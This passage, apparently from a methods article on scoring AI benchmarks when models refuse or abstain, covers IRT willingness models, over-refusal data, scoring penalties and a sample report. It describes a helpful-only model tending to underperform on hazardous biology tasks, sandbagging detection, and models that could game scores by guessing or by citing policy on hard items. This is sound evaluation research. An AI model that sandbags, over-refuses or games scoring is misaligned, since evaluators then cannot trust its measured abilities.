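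Paired scores are missing for the tasks where the safeguards matter most. Anthropic gives no separate Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the classifiers block such tasks. The biology benchmark scores Anthropic reports are for Mythos 5. On the BioMysteryBench problems that human experts could not solve, Mythos 5 scored 46.1 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 40.0 percent. If Fable 5's classifiers blocked all of these problems, its score with the fallback to Opus 4.8 would be about 6 points below the underlying model's score.

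Outside evaluators usually can't run this comparison themselves. At its release, Mythos 5 was available only to a small number of vetted partners. Evaluators could instead send the refused questions to the developer and ask for the answers, but they would have to reveal questions that may be secret and trust the developer's run.

A version of a model with fewer safeguards may still refuse or underperform. For some of its tests of Mythos 5 on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. On a small fraction of hazardous or dual-use biology tasks, this version showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming, although Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic did not directly compare this version's performance with that of the final Mythos 5, but expected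 their abilities in this area to be similar. If a helpful-only version underperforms on the refused questions, its answers will understate the quality of the withheld answers and make the estimate of δ too high.

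## Fitting the models to AI data and testing whether willingness is one trait

Evaluators who can't obtain the withheld answers have to estimate ability from the answers and refusals they have. Psychometricians designed the joint and tree models for data with many test-takers and few items, like PISA's. AI benchmarks can have far more items than test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, had 5,255 items and 192 AI models.

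### Few models and many items

The joint model has three parameters for each item (a, b and β), so it has 3,000 item parameters for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If the evaluator tests 100 AI models, each parameter is estimated from at most 100 responses.

Results at this scale can depend heavily on the choice of equation. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses of 81 AI models to 398 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model passes by refusing. They fitted several IRT models to 80 percent of the responses and predicted the rest. Their published error scores imply that the Rasch model gave the actual outcome a probability of 72 percent on average (a geometric mean), while the 2PL, which adds a separate discrimination for each item, gave it only 63 percent. A three-parameter model did as well as the Rasch model,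 so the number of parameters can't be the only cause of the 2PL's worse predictions. The fitting procedure probably matters too.

Priors are the usual remedy, and they made Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' discrimination estimates much more stable, but each estimate then partly reflects the analyst's expectations.

The same applies to ρ, the correlation between ability and willingness. Suppose data from 30 AI models give an estimate of −0.3 with a standard error of 0.17. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 pulls this to −0.23. If the true correlation is strong, the prior makes it look weaker. Setting ρ to zero is the same as dropping the refusals, so such a prior also limits how much refusals can change the ability estimates.

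### Models from the same developer

Four developers (Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI and Google) made 88 of the 192 AI models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Models from the same developer often share training methods and filters, so they are not independent test-takers.

Suppose 20 developers each supply ten AI models, and differences between developers account for half the variance in both ability and willingness. If the true ρ is zero, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.13, the same as with 62 unrelated models. An analyst who treats all 200 models as independent would report a standard error of 0.07.

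The analyst can add a developer effect to the equation for answering, so that a model's willingness is its developer's average plus the model's own deviation. If ability gets a developer effect as well, the correlation between the models' own deviations no longer depends on differences between developers. But this discards much of the data, because a developer with only one model contributes nothing to the estimate of that correlation and a developer with two contributes very little.

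A developer's average can also be a poor guide to its individual models. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports refusal rates for 21 AI models in a test based on a 44-item personality questionnaire. GPT-5 nano refused 62.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 mini 1.5 percent. If the analyst chooses a prior in which models from one developer are similar, it will pull such estimates too close together.

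### Refusal rates near 0 or 1

In the same test, seven of the 21 models never refused, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.5 percent of the time. When a model answers every question, the likelihood keeps rising as its willingness, ξ, increases, so the data alone give no finite estimate of ξ. Adding a prior makes the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends on which prior is used.

For example, suppose an AI model answers all 50 questions, each with β = 0. The most probable value of ξ is 2.8 if willingness has a standard deviation of 1 across AI models, and 4.6 if the standard deviation is 3. With ρ = 0.6, willingness alone would predict an ability 1.7 standard deviations above average in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The analyst can estimate the standard deviation from the other AI models, but the estimate will be imprecise if many of them also refuse nothing or refuse nearly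 everything.

Small differences between rates near 0 or 100 percent can also look large on the latent trait scale. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks. On one benchmark of 1,000 items, 67 of 77 AI models gave safe responses more than 95 percent of the time, yet their estimated traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues consider it an advantage of IRT that it separates models with similar raw scores. But the estimates at the top are very uncertain. If all items were equally difficult, a Rasch estimate for a model with one unsafe response in 1,000 would have a standard error of about 1.0, compared with 0.16 for a model with 43 unsafe responses. The same calculation applies to a model that refuses one question in 1,000.

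### Items that every model refuses

An item on which all AI models behave alike can't help to rank them, and such items can make up most of a benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* publishes the responses of six AI models to 938 questions that a model should not answer. Each model gave harmful responses to between 0.3 and 9.1 percent of the questions. There were about 190 harmful responses in total, so at least three-quarters of the questions got no harmful response from any model.

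Researchers often discard these items. Spagliardi and colleagues remove any item whose variance across AI models is 0.01 or less. With 29 to 82 models per sample, this removes only the items on which every model behaved alike. Discarding them does no harm if the aim is to rank models on safety. On a capability benchmark, however, the difficulty of an item that every model refuses is unknown, and discarding the item changes what the benchmark covers.

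Alternatively, the analyst can pool items by topic, assuming that the difficulties of items on one topic vary around a common average, and that their β values do too. If all the AI models refuse one toxin question but some answer other toxin questions, the analyst can estimate the refused question's difficulty from the others. This assumes that the refused question is typical of its topic, which may be false if models refuse it because it is more advanced. If every model refuses the whole topic, pooling doesn't help because there are no answers on that topic to estimate from.

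### When the topic alone decides

If a filter refuses questions based only on their topic, and the evaluator has recorded each question's topic, the refusals are missing at random. If one ability governs all topics and what the filter blocks is unrelated to that ability, the analyst can drop the refusals and still estimate the ability without bias. For example, if the filter blocks biology questions, the analyst can use the model's chemistry answers to estimate how well it would do on biology.

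If biology depends on a partly separate ability, the chemistry answers are less informative about it. Suppose an AI model has a chemistry ability of 1.5, which the evaluator knows precisely, and a filter blocks every biology question. Across AI models, let both abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let r be the correlation between them. The model's biology ability then has an expected value of 1.5r and a variance of 1 − r². The table shows the accuracy this implies on a biology question of average difficulty.

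| Correlation between the two abilities (r) | Accuracy at the expected ability | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | none |
| 0.8 | 77% | 51% to 91% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 28% to 92% |
| 0 | 50% | 12% to 88% |

An IRT model with one ability would give the 82 percent in every case. More chemistry questions would not narrow the ranges in the other rows, because they are already calculated as if the chemistry ability were known exactly.

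The value of r has to come from AI models that answer both topics, and these may differ from the filtered model. A developer may have added a biology filter because its own tests showed that the model was unusually good at biology. Refusals would then depend on an ability the evaluator can't observe, which would make them nonignorable even though the filter doesn't depend on any individual answer.

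In *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Claude Fable 5 came close to refusing by topic. It refused every task in 12 of the 32 task families, none in 16 and some in the other four. Difficulty explained little of this pattern. The refused tasks averaged 0.309 and the answered ones 0.262 on a difficulty scale based on the results of eight other AI models, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.47). Fable 5 refused all ten of the basic protein tasks, which were easy (0.144), and none of the four tasks linking genes to traits, which were hard (0.667).

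*DISCERN* warns that a non-significant difference doesn't show that the data are missing at random. It also doesn't give Fable 5 its own overall score.

These data would distort the joint model's estimates, just as the blanks left after a filter stops a multi-step task do. The model would treat ten refused protein tasks as ten pieces of evidence about Fable 5's willingness, although one filter rule could have caused all ten refusals. Counting each family as one observation would avoid this but would ignore differences within the four mixed families.

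### Refusal traits across eight safety benchmarks

A single ξ implies that if one AI model is more willing than another on one topic, it is also more willing on the rest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who have the largest relevant dataset, estimated a separate trait for each of 134 AI models on each of eight safety benchmarks. They then looked for factors, which are shared traits that explain why some of the eight estimates rise and fall together. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent.

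The three factors are refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness gives some support for a general willingness trait. Three benchmarks of harmful requests are at one end of this factor, and OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores to models that answer harmless requests that look harmful, is at the other. Models that did better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both benchmarks of harmful requests, tended to refuse more of these harmless requests (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with the OR-Bench-Hard score). Refusals on a science benchmark are probably most like those on OR-Bench-Hard, since the questions are legitimate but can look dangerous.

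Other results are evidence against a single trait. Two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, form the contextual harm factor, which has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness. They are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that score replies by phrase matching, so the scoring method may account for part of the separation. Do-Not-Answer belongs with truthfulness, which is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). This is plausible because a model can respond safely without refusing. In one of Stanford AIMS Lab's examples, GPT-4 advises someone caught driving under the influence to hire a lawyer, and the reply counts as safe.

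The number of factors is uncertain. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted traits directly to the 5,055 items, the BIC was best with two dimensions, but predictions of held-out models' responses kept improving with three and four. They conclude only that there are at least two. They also left out 35 AI models because a judge had failed to score at least one of their responses. If judges fail more often on ambiguous refusals, excluding these models could have affected the factors.

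### The audit of HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues tested whether refusals within one benchmark, HarmBench, reflect a single trait. They divided it into 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Using a separate trait for each group raised the average probability of the held-out outcomes to 77 percent, from 72 percent for the best one-trait model. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60.

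They conclude that HarmBench does not measure a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. The copyright items probably account for much of this result. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised, so it can pass because it doesn't remember the words. Without these items, using two traits instead of one raised the average probability only from 75 to 76 percent, though the improvement appeared in all five of their data splits. One trait may be nearly good enough for predicting refusals of ordinary harmful requests.

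They also checked whether a model's developer mattered. If one trait explains refusals, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same estimated level of that trait should be equally likely to refuse any given item. Psychometricians call a violation of this differential item functioning. The researchers found it in 13 of the 398 items when they matched models on a single trait, but in only one item when they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests.

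This fits the idea that different developers are strict about different kinds of request, which a single willingness score hides. But matching on a narrower trait can also remove real differences between developers, because the same items are used both to match the models and to test them. The sample was also small, with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic.

Both studies suggest that an evaluator with a capability benchmark should start with a separate willingness trait for each broad topic, then merge traits that prove highly correlated. Estimating each additional trait requires more AI models, so an evaluator with only 30 models may have to use one trait and check individual models.

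### Checking whether one trait fits an individual model

Person-fit statistics provide this check. They measure how probable a test-taker's pattern of responses is, given the estimated trait. Suppose that, given its estimated willingness, an AI model has a 0.9 probability of answering each of four ordinary questions and a 0.2 probability of answering each of two toxin questions. If it refuses only the toxin questions, its pattern has a probability of 0.42. If it answers both toxin questions and refuses two particular ordinary ones, it has still answered four of the six questions, but the pattern's probability is 0.0003. The usual statistic, l<sub>z</sub>, is the logarithm of the pattern's probability minus the expected value of that logarithm, divided by the logarithm's standard deviation.

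Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested l<sub>z</sub> by telling AI models to be as cautious as possible. They call this prompted sandbagging. Sandbagging usually means deliberate underperformance, but these models were refusing harmful requests more often, not failing questions on purpose. Some models were told to be cautious about every item, some only about one category of harm, and some only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers ran each kind about 30 times and set the threshold so that 10 percent of ordinary models would fail the test.

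| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by l<sub>z</sub> |
|---|---|
| One category of harm | 90% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| All items | 35% |

A filter that covers one topic should produce a pattern like the one in the first row, so the same statistic, calculated from the matrix R, could identify AI models for which a single ξ is misleading. The test usually misses caution about every item, because such caution resembles a lower willingness to answer. The evaluator can detect it only with an earlier estimate for the same model. Comparing the two estimates detected 84 percent of these runs.

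An AI model's willingness can also change with the request settings. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several configurations on two moral questions in a veterinary context. With a fixed reasoning budget, the model refused none of 480 requests. With reasoning turned off or set to low effort, it refused between 471 and 479 times. An evaluator should therefore enter each configuration as its own row in the response matrix, and link the rows so that they don't count as unrelated models.

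### Declining to answer political questions

The closest published model of real non-answers concerns political opinions. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) gave six AI models 105 statements about American social and economic policy. The six were GPT-3.5, a small Llama 3.2 model, and two versions of each that the researchers had trained, one to be liberal and one to be conservative. Another AI model sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

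The analysis of the replies has two stages, much like the two-node tree. A 2PL model describes whether the AI model declines to answer. For the replies that take a position, a model for ordered categories then estimates how far the AI model leans left or right.

| AI model | Preferred not to answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% |
| Liberal GPT-3.5 | 0.4% |
| Conservative GPT-3.5 | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% |
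| Liberal Llama | 3.5% |
| Conservative Llama | 12.6% |

The results show that further training can greatly change a model's willingness to answer. Wachter and colleagues also conclude that standard models are less biased than earlier studies claimed, because these models mostly avoid taking a position. That conclusion is less certain for GPT-3.5, because its leaning has to be estimated from the 7 percent of replies in which it answered. If it answers only uncontroversial statements, those replies could make it look more neutral than it is.

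The study reports no correlation between the traits at the two stages, so it doesn't test whether refusals are nonignorable. Political statements also have no correct answer, so the second trait is an opinion rather than an ability.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. Wachter and colleagues ran each statement 105 times on each model and treated the 630 runs as 630 respondents, to satisfy a rule of thumb that a test needs five respondents per item. But runs of one model resemble each other, so they can't replace additional models. The rates in the table imply that differences between the models account for about 60 percent of the variance in whether a run declines to answer. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 630 runs give about as much information about the average rate as ten independent respondents.

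### A model in which too much willingness also hurts

In the joint model, more willingness always means more answers. For some questions the best response is to decline, so an AI model can be too willing as well as not willing enough. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a model for such cases. Each item has an ideal band, from b<sub>l</sub> to b<sub>u</sub>, and the AI model is likely to succeed if its tendency θ lies within the band:

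P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b<sub>l</sub>)) × σ(a′(b<sub>u</sub> − θ))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the S-shaped curve of the 2PL, and θ is a tendency instead of an ability. The first curve rises as θ passes the lower limit and the second falls as it passes the upper limit, so their product is a hill. If r is half the width of the band and a is the item's basic slope, the other two terms are:

a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1

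A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

The term A makes the probability of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The term a′ makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability near 0.5 at the band's limits. For a band from −1 to 1 with a = 1, an AI model's probability of success is 100 percent at θ = 0, 57 percent at θ = 1 and 7 percent at θ = 2.

If a stronger tendency never does harm, b<sub>u</sub> is infinite and the formula becomes the 2PL. This happens on a benchmark where every question has an answer and a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. The upper limit matters when some questions have no answer or when wrong answers lose marks.

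Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the idea on the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, which they call ultracrepidarianism. They used system prompts to make AI models cautious, neutral or overconfident, and gave them 360 questions, each with a passage. Half of the questions could not be answered from the passage, and the model was supposed to say so. They then trained a classifier to predict which questions each model would get right. One version used ratings of each question's demands on 18 abilities, and another added a rating of the ideal band for answering beyond one's knowledge.

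They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is guessing).

| Prompt | Ability ratings only | With the added rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Neutral | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| Overconfident | 0.670 | 0.689 |

The gains are small, and the predictions for GPT-4o got worse with the neutral and overconfident prompts. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding ratings for three tendencies improved the classifier's AUROC by 0.019 when it was tested on a benchmark left out of its training data. When the training data included questions from the same benchmarks, the improvement was only 0.0015, which could be chance.

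The test also supports the formula only indirectly. The added information was a rating of the question, so the classifier never used the AI model's estimated θ or the hill-shaped curve. Because success is the only outcome modelled, a refusal and a wrong answer to an answerable question both count as failures, and the model can't estimate what a refused answer would have been. It is useful for measuring caution but does not replace the joint model.

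*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up released in October 2026, provides more material for such tests, with rating guides and 8,376 questions for 28 tendencies. None of the 28 is refusing hazardous requests, and the closest is probably answering beyond one's knowledge. An AI rater chose each question's exact intended band in 30.5 percent of cases, and was within one level at both ends in 83.2 percent. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the questions to estimate any AI model's tendencies. Every intended band extends to one end of the scale, so no single question tests for both too much and too little of a tendency.

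### No joint model of refusals on a capability benchmark

Searches of arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, found no study that fits the joint model, or a tree with correlated traits, to real refusals on a capability benchmark. Journals or company reports may contain one. Even the sign of ρ for AI models therefore appears to be unknown.

Several studies have done parts of such an analysis. Wachter and colleagues modelled real non-answers, but to political statements. Qu and colleagues simulated missing responses, with 200 to 5,000 AI models and 1,000 items, and found that their estimates became less accurate as more responses went missing. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) records whether each questionnaire item went unanswered, which gives the matrix R, but analyses non-answer rates separately from the scores.

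Public data are also limited. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page has results for 23 AI models on questions that a model should decline to answer. Its 31 columns hold summary scores instead of individual responses, so researchers can't use them to fit the joint model. The page also lists the models only by code, so they can't estimate developer effects.

With individual responses, an analyst could test whether willingness is one trait by hiding all of some AI models' responses on one topic and predicting their refusals from their responses on the other topics. Hiding responses at random is an easier test, because the analyst can still see the same model's other refusals on the same topic.

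Before trusting an estimate of ρ, the analyst should also simulate datasets with known values of ρ, such as −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the same numbers of AI models, items and refusals as the real data. If the estimates from the simulated datasets don't distinguish these values, the real data can't determine ρ either.

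## Choosing a treatment and reporting it

How to treat refusals depends on what the score is for, so the evaluator should decide on that purpose before running the benchmark. This also removes the temptation to pick the treatment that favours a particular model.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Treatment | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| How many correct answers a user gets | Count non-answers as wrong, or use the fallback's answers if users have the fallback turned on | Users have the same safeguards, harness and settings as the test, and a non-answer is worth no more than a wrong answer |
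| What the underlying model could do | Recover the withheld answers, or estimate full-set accuracy over a range of δ | Recovered answers are as good as volunteered ones, or the true δ lies within the range |
| How well the model knows its limits | Take points off for wrong answers but not for abstentions | The penalty matches the cost of an error, and the model takes it into account |
| How willing the model is to answer | Report the rate of each kind of non-answer among the questions where it could have occurred | The codes are accurate, and the questions resemble the ones of interest |

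An evaluator who wants to know what the underlying model could do should start with the worst-case bounds, because these alone sometimes settle a comparison. If one model leads another by 8 points when non-answers count as wrong, and the trailing model left fewer than 8 percent of the questions unanswered, the leading model also has higher full-set accuracy.

If the bounds overlap, the next step is to recover a random sample of the withheld answers. When that is impossible, the evaluator can fit an IRT model that drops the refusals, then vary δ to see whether the ranking of the AI models changes. The joint model with a willingness trait is worth fitting mainly when many AI models each answered few questions.

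Truncated replies need a separate rule. If the token limit is part of the task, a truncated reply counts as a failure. If the limit is only a default in the test software, the evaluator should raise it and run the question again.

### How scoring rules reward guessing or declining

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, so a scoring rule can influence how models behave. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the most common rule, one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, rewards guessing. Under this rule an abstention scores zero and a guess that might be right has an expected score above zero, so a model that maximises its expected score never abstains, however unsure it is.

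On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5 mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Most benchmarks likewise give no credit for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found only one, WildBench, that could give any credit for "I don't know".

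The rule can also discourage developers from adopting a useful change. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The published scores imply these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
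| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, yet it lowered the accuracy of all four models. If scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, all four would score higher with the check.

Leaving abstentions out of the score creates the opposite incentive, which Robitzsch warned about in student tests. Answering another question then raises a model's expected score only if its chance of getting that question right is higher than its current score. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance on each of 50 questions and a 60 percent chance on each of another 50. Its expected score is 75 percent if it answers everything and 90 percent if it declines the harder half, even though it gives 30 fewer correct answers on average. An IRT model that drops refusals corrects for this only where the declined questions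 are hard for most AI models.

Policy refusals create different incentives because a model may refuse on policy grounds even when it isn't uncertain. Counting these refusals as wrong gives a developer a reason to loosen its safeguards. Excluding them removes that reason, but a model could then raise its score by citing policy when it declines hard items. The evaluator can look for this by checking whether policy refusals are more common on the harder items within each topic.

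### The confidence threshold under a penalty

A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns r points. A model with probability p of being right has this expected score if it answers:

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than r, which gives:

p > (L + r) / (1 + L)

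The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. When abstentions earn nothing, t = L / (1 + L), so the penalty that produces a chosen threshold is L = t / (1 − t).

For example, if a wrong answer loses 3 points and an abstention scores 0, the threshold is 3/4. At 60 percent confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80 percent, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

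The same threshold results from a reward of 0.75 for abstaining and no penalty. Kalai and colleagues prefer this form because its incentives are easier to understand. In the same way, NAEP's quarter of a point for an omitted four-option item sets the threshold at 0.25. (Evaluators who copy the rule from the 2025 paper should check the numbers, since Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75 there, and their own formula gives 3.)

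### Whether models follow a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that models can adjust to the penalty. When they did this on SimpleQA, the four models in the table above abstained more as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so behaviour under a stated rule may differ from everyday behaviour.

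Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that smaller open models respond far more to the wording of the prompt than to the threshold. The main sample was 12 checkpoints, one from each of three training stages of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On 500 short factual questions, Moon varied the stated threshold and, separately, whether the prompt included an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate.

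| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should make a model abstain at least as often.

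With the line, abstention was already so high at the lowest threshold that it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38 to 66 percent of the questions with the line, and the higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Decisions on individual questions were also inconsistent. A model whose confidence in an answer is fixed can't consistently decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 and answer it at 0.9. Without the line, the checkpoints made such choices on an average of 13.5 percent of the questions, and the worst checkpoint did so on 40 percent. Even when Moon told the checkpoints how likely their answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare that number with the threshold, the threshold still had almost no effect on their choices.

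The checkpoints had some usable information about which of their answers were right. Moon asked them whether each answer was correct, recalibrated the resulting probabilities on questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. The share of questions answered then fell from 46 percent at a threshold of 0.5 to 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9.

A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is weighing its confidence against the penalty, and it is poor evidence that the model can't answer the questions. With the line and a threshold of 0.5, the final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions, but it answered 32 percent of those correctly when told never to abstain.

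These results may not apply to larger models, since the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. The results still give evaluators a reason to test at least two thresholds with otherwise identical wording. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers.

Researchers should also report what they counted as an abstention. For one reasoning model, Moon's grading model classified 20 percent of replies as abstentions, while a rule that checked for an explicit statement in the first sentence found only 1 percent.

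### How AA-Omniscience scores non-answers

AA-Omniscience, a prominent benchmark of factual knowledge, penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2025) justified the penalty in its launch post by arguing that grading without one encourages models to attempt every question, as Kalai and colleagues also argue.

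The current version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a grading model labels each reply correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three measures based on these labels:

| Measure | Definition | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Net Score | Percentage correct minus percentage incorrect | Gemini 4 Carbon (54) |
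| Accuracy | Correct / all questions | Claude Fable 5.1 (68%) |
| Hallucination rate | Incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted) | Gemini 4 Argon (4%, lower is better) |

The Net Score takes off one point for a wrong answer and none for an abstention, so its confidence threshold is 50 percent.

The published scores for Carbon and Fable 5.1 show how much the choice of measure matters. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11 percent and its Net Score imply that it answered about 63 percent of the questions and got 93 percent of those right. Fable 5.1 got 68 percent of all the questions right and has a Net Score of 46, which implies that it answered about 90 percent and got 76 percent of those right. Both calculations treat partial answers as unanswered. These figures don't show which model knows more, because Carbon would pass Fable 5.1's 68 percent if it could correctly answer more than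 about a quarter of the questions it left unanswered.

The hallucination rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate can rise when a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered another 1 percent of all the questions, taken from those it now leaves unanswered. Its accuracy would rise from 68 to 69 percent, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from about 69 percent (22/32) to 71 percent (22/31). Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 percent, so the model would gain almost nothing on the index from the extra correct answers.

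The four labels also don't record why a model failed to answer. A policy refusal presumably counts as "not attempted", just like "I don't know", so such refusals can lower a model's hallucination rate. The Claude results are marked "Default Fallback", which suggests that a second model may have supplied some of the answers. Artificial Analysis notes that scores may be lower when every available provider blocks a question, but considers the effect immaterial.

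### A minimum report, with two models that swap places

The table below shows the minimum to report for a capability benchmark, using invented results for two models, G and H, on 1,000 questions. Other AI models did as well on the questions that G and H left unanswered as on the rest, so the estimates need no adjustment for difficulty.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 665 | 600 |
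| Wrong answers | 285 | 150 |
| Provider blocks | 0 | 150 |
| Policy refusals | 20 | 30 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 70 |
| Refusals partway, truncated or unparseable replies | 0 | 0 |
| Score with non-answers as wrong | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Answered-only score | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Worst-case bounds on full-set accuracy | 66.5% to 71.5% | 60.0% to 85.0% |
| Estimated full-set accuracy over the range of δ | 68% to 70% | 73% to 82% |
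| Range of δ | −1 to 1 for policy refusals, 0 to 2 for abstentions | The same, and −1 to 1 for provider blocks |
| Safeguards | No provider filter | Filter on incoming prompts, no fallback |
| Harness and settings | Name, version, system prompt, reasoning effort, token limit, dates | The same |

The evaluator should also explain how they chose the range for δ, report the judge's error rates for each model, and quote any part of the prompt that mentions abstaining. Publishing the code and the mark for every question lets readers apply a different treatment.

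G leads by 6.5 points when non-answers count as wrong, but H leads by 10 points on the answered-only score. The standard error of each difference is about 2 points, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance.

On questions like these, with both systems set up as tested, G will give more correct answers than H but also nearly twice as many wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good, H is the better choice even with its filter on.

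H is probably also the more able model. The bounds allow either order, because G's lead of 6.5 points is smaller than the 25 percent of questions that H left unanswered. But the two models' estimates over the range of δ don't overlap. With G at the top of its range, H would fall behind only if δ were above about 1.7 for all of H's non-answers. That would be surprising for the blocked questions, since the filter acted only on the prompts, and other models did no worse on those questions than on the rest. Some doubt remains because the two ranges are only 3 points apart at their closest, and sampling error alone is about 2 points.

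The report doesn't show that H is better than G at abstaining on questions it would get wrong. H would score higher under a penalty for wrong answers, but so would any model that is right more often when it answers. To test whether H abstains more selectively, the evaluator would need H's best guesses for the 70 questions it abstained on and G's best guesses for the 30 it abstained on.

The report also does not show that H itself is much less willing to answer than G, because the provider's filter caused 150 of H's 250 non-answers. H declined on policy grounds 3.5 percent of the 850 questions that reached it, compared with 2 percent for G, but the filter may have removed the questions H was most likely to decline.
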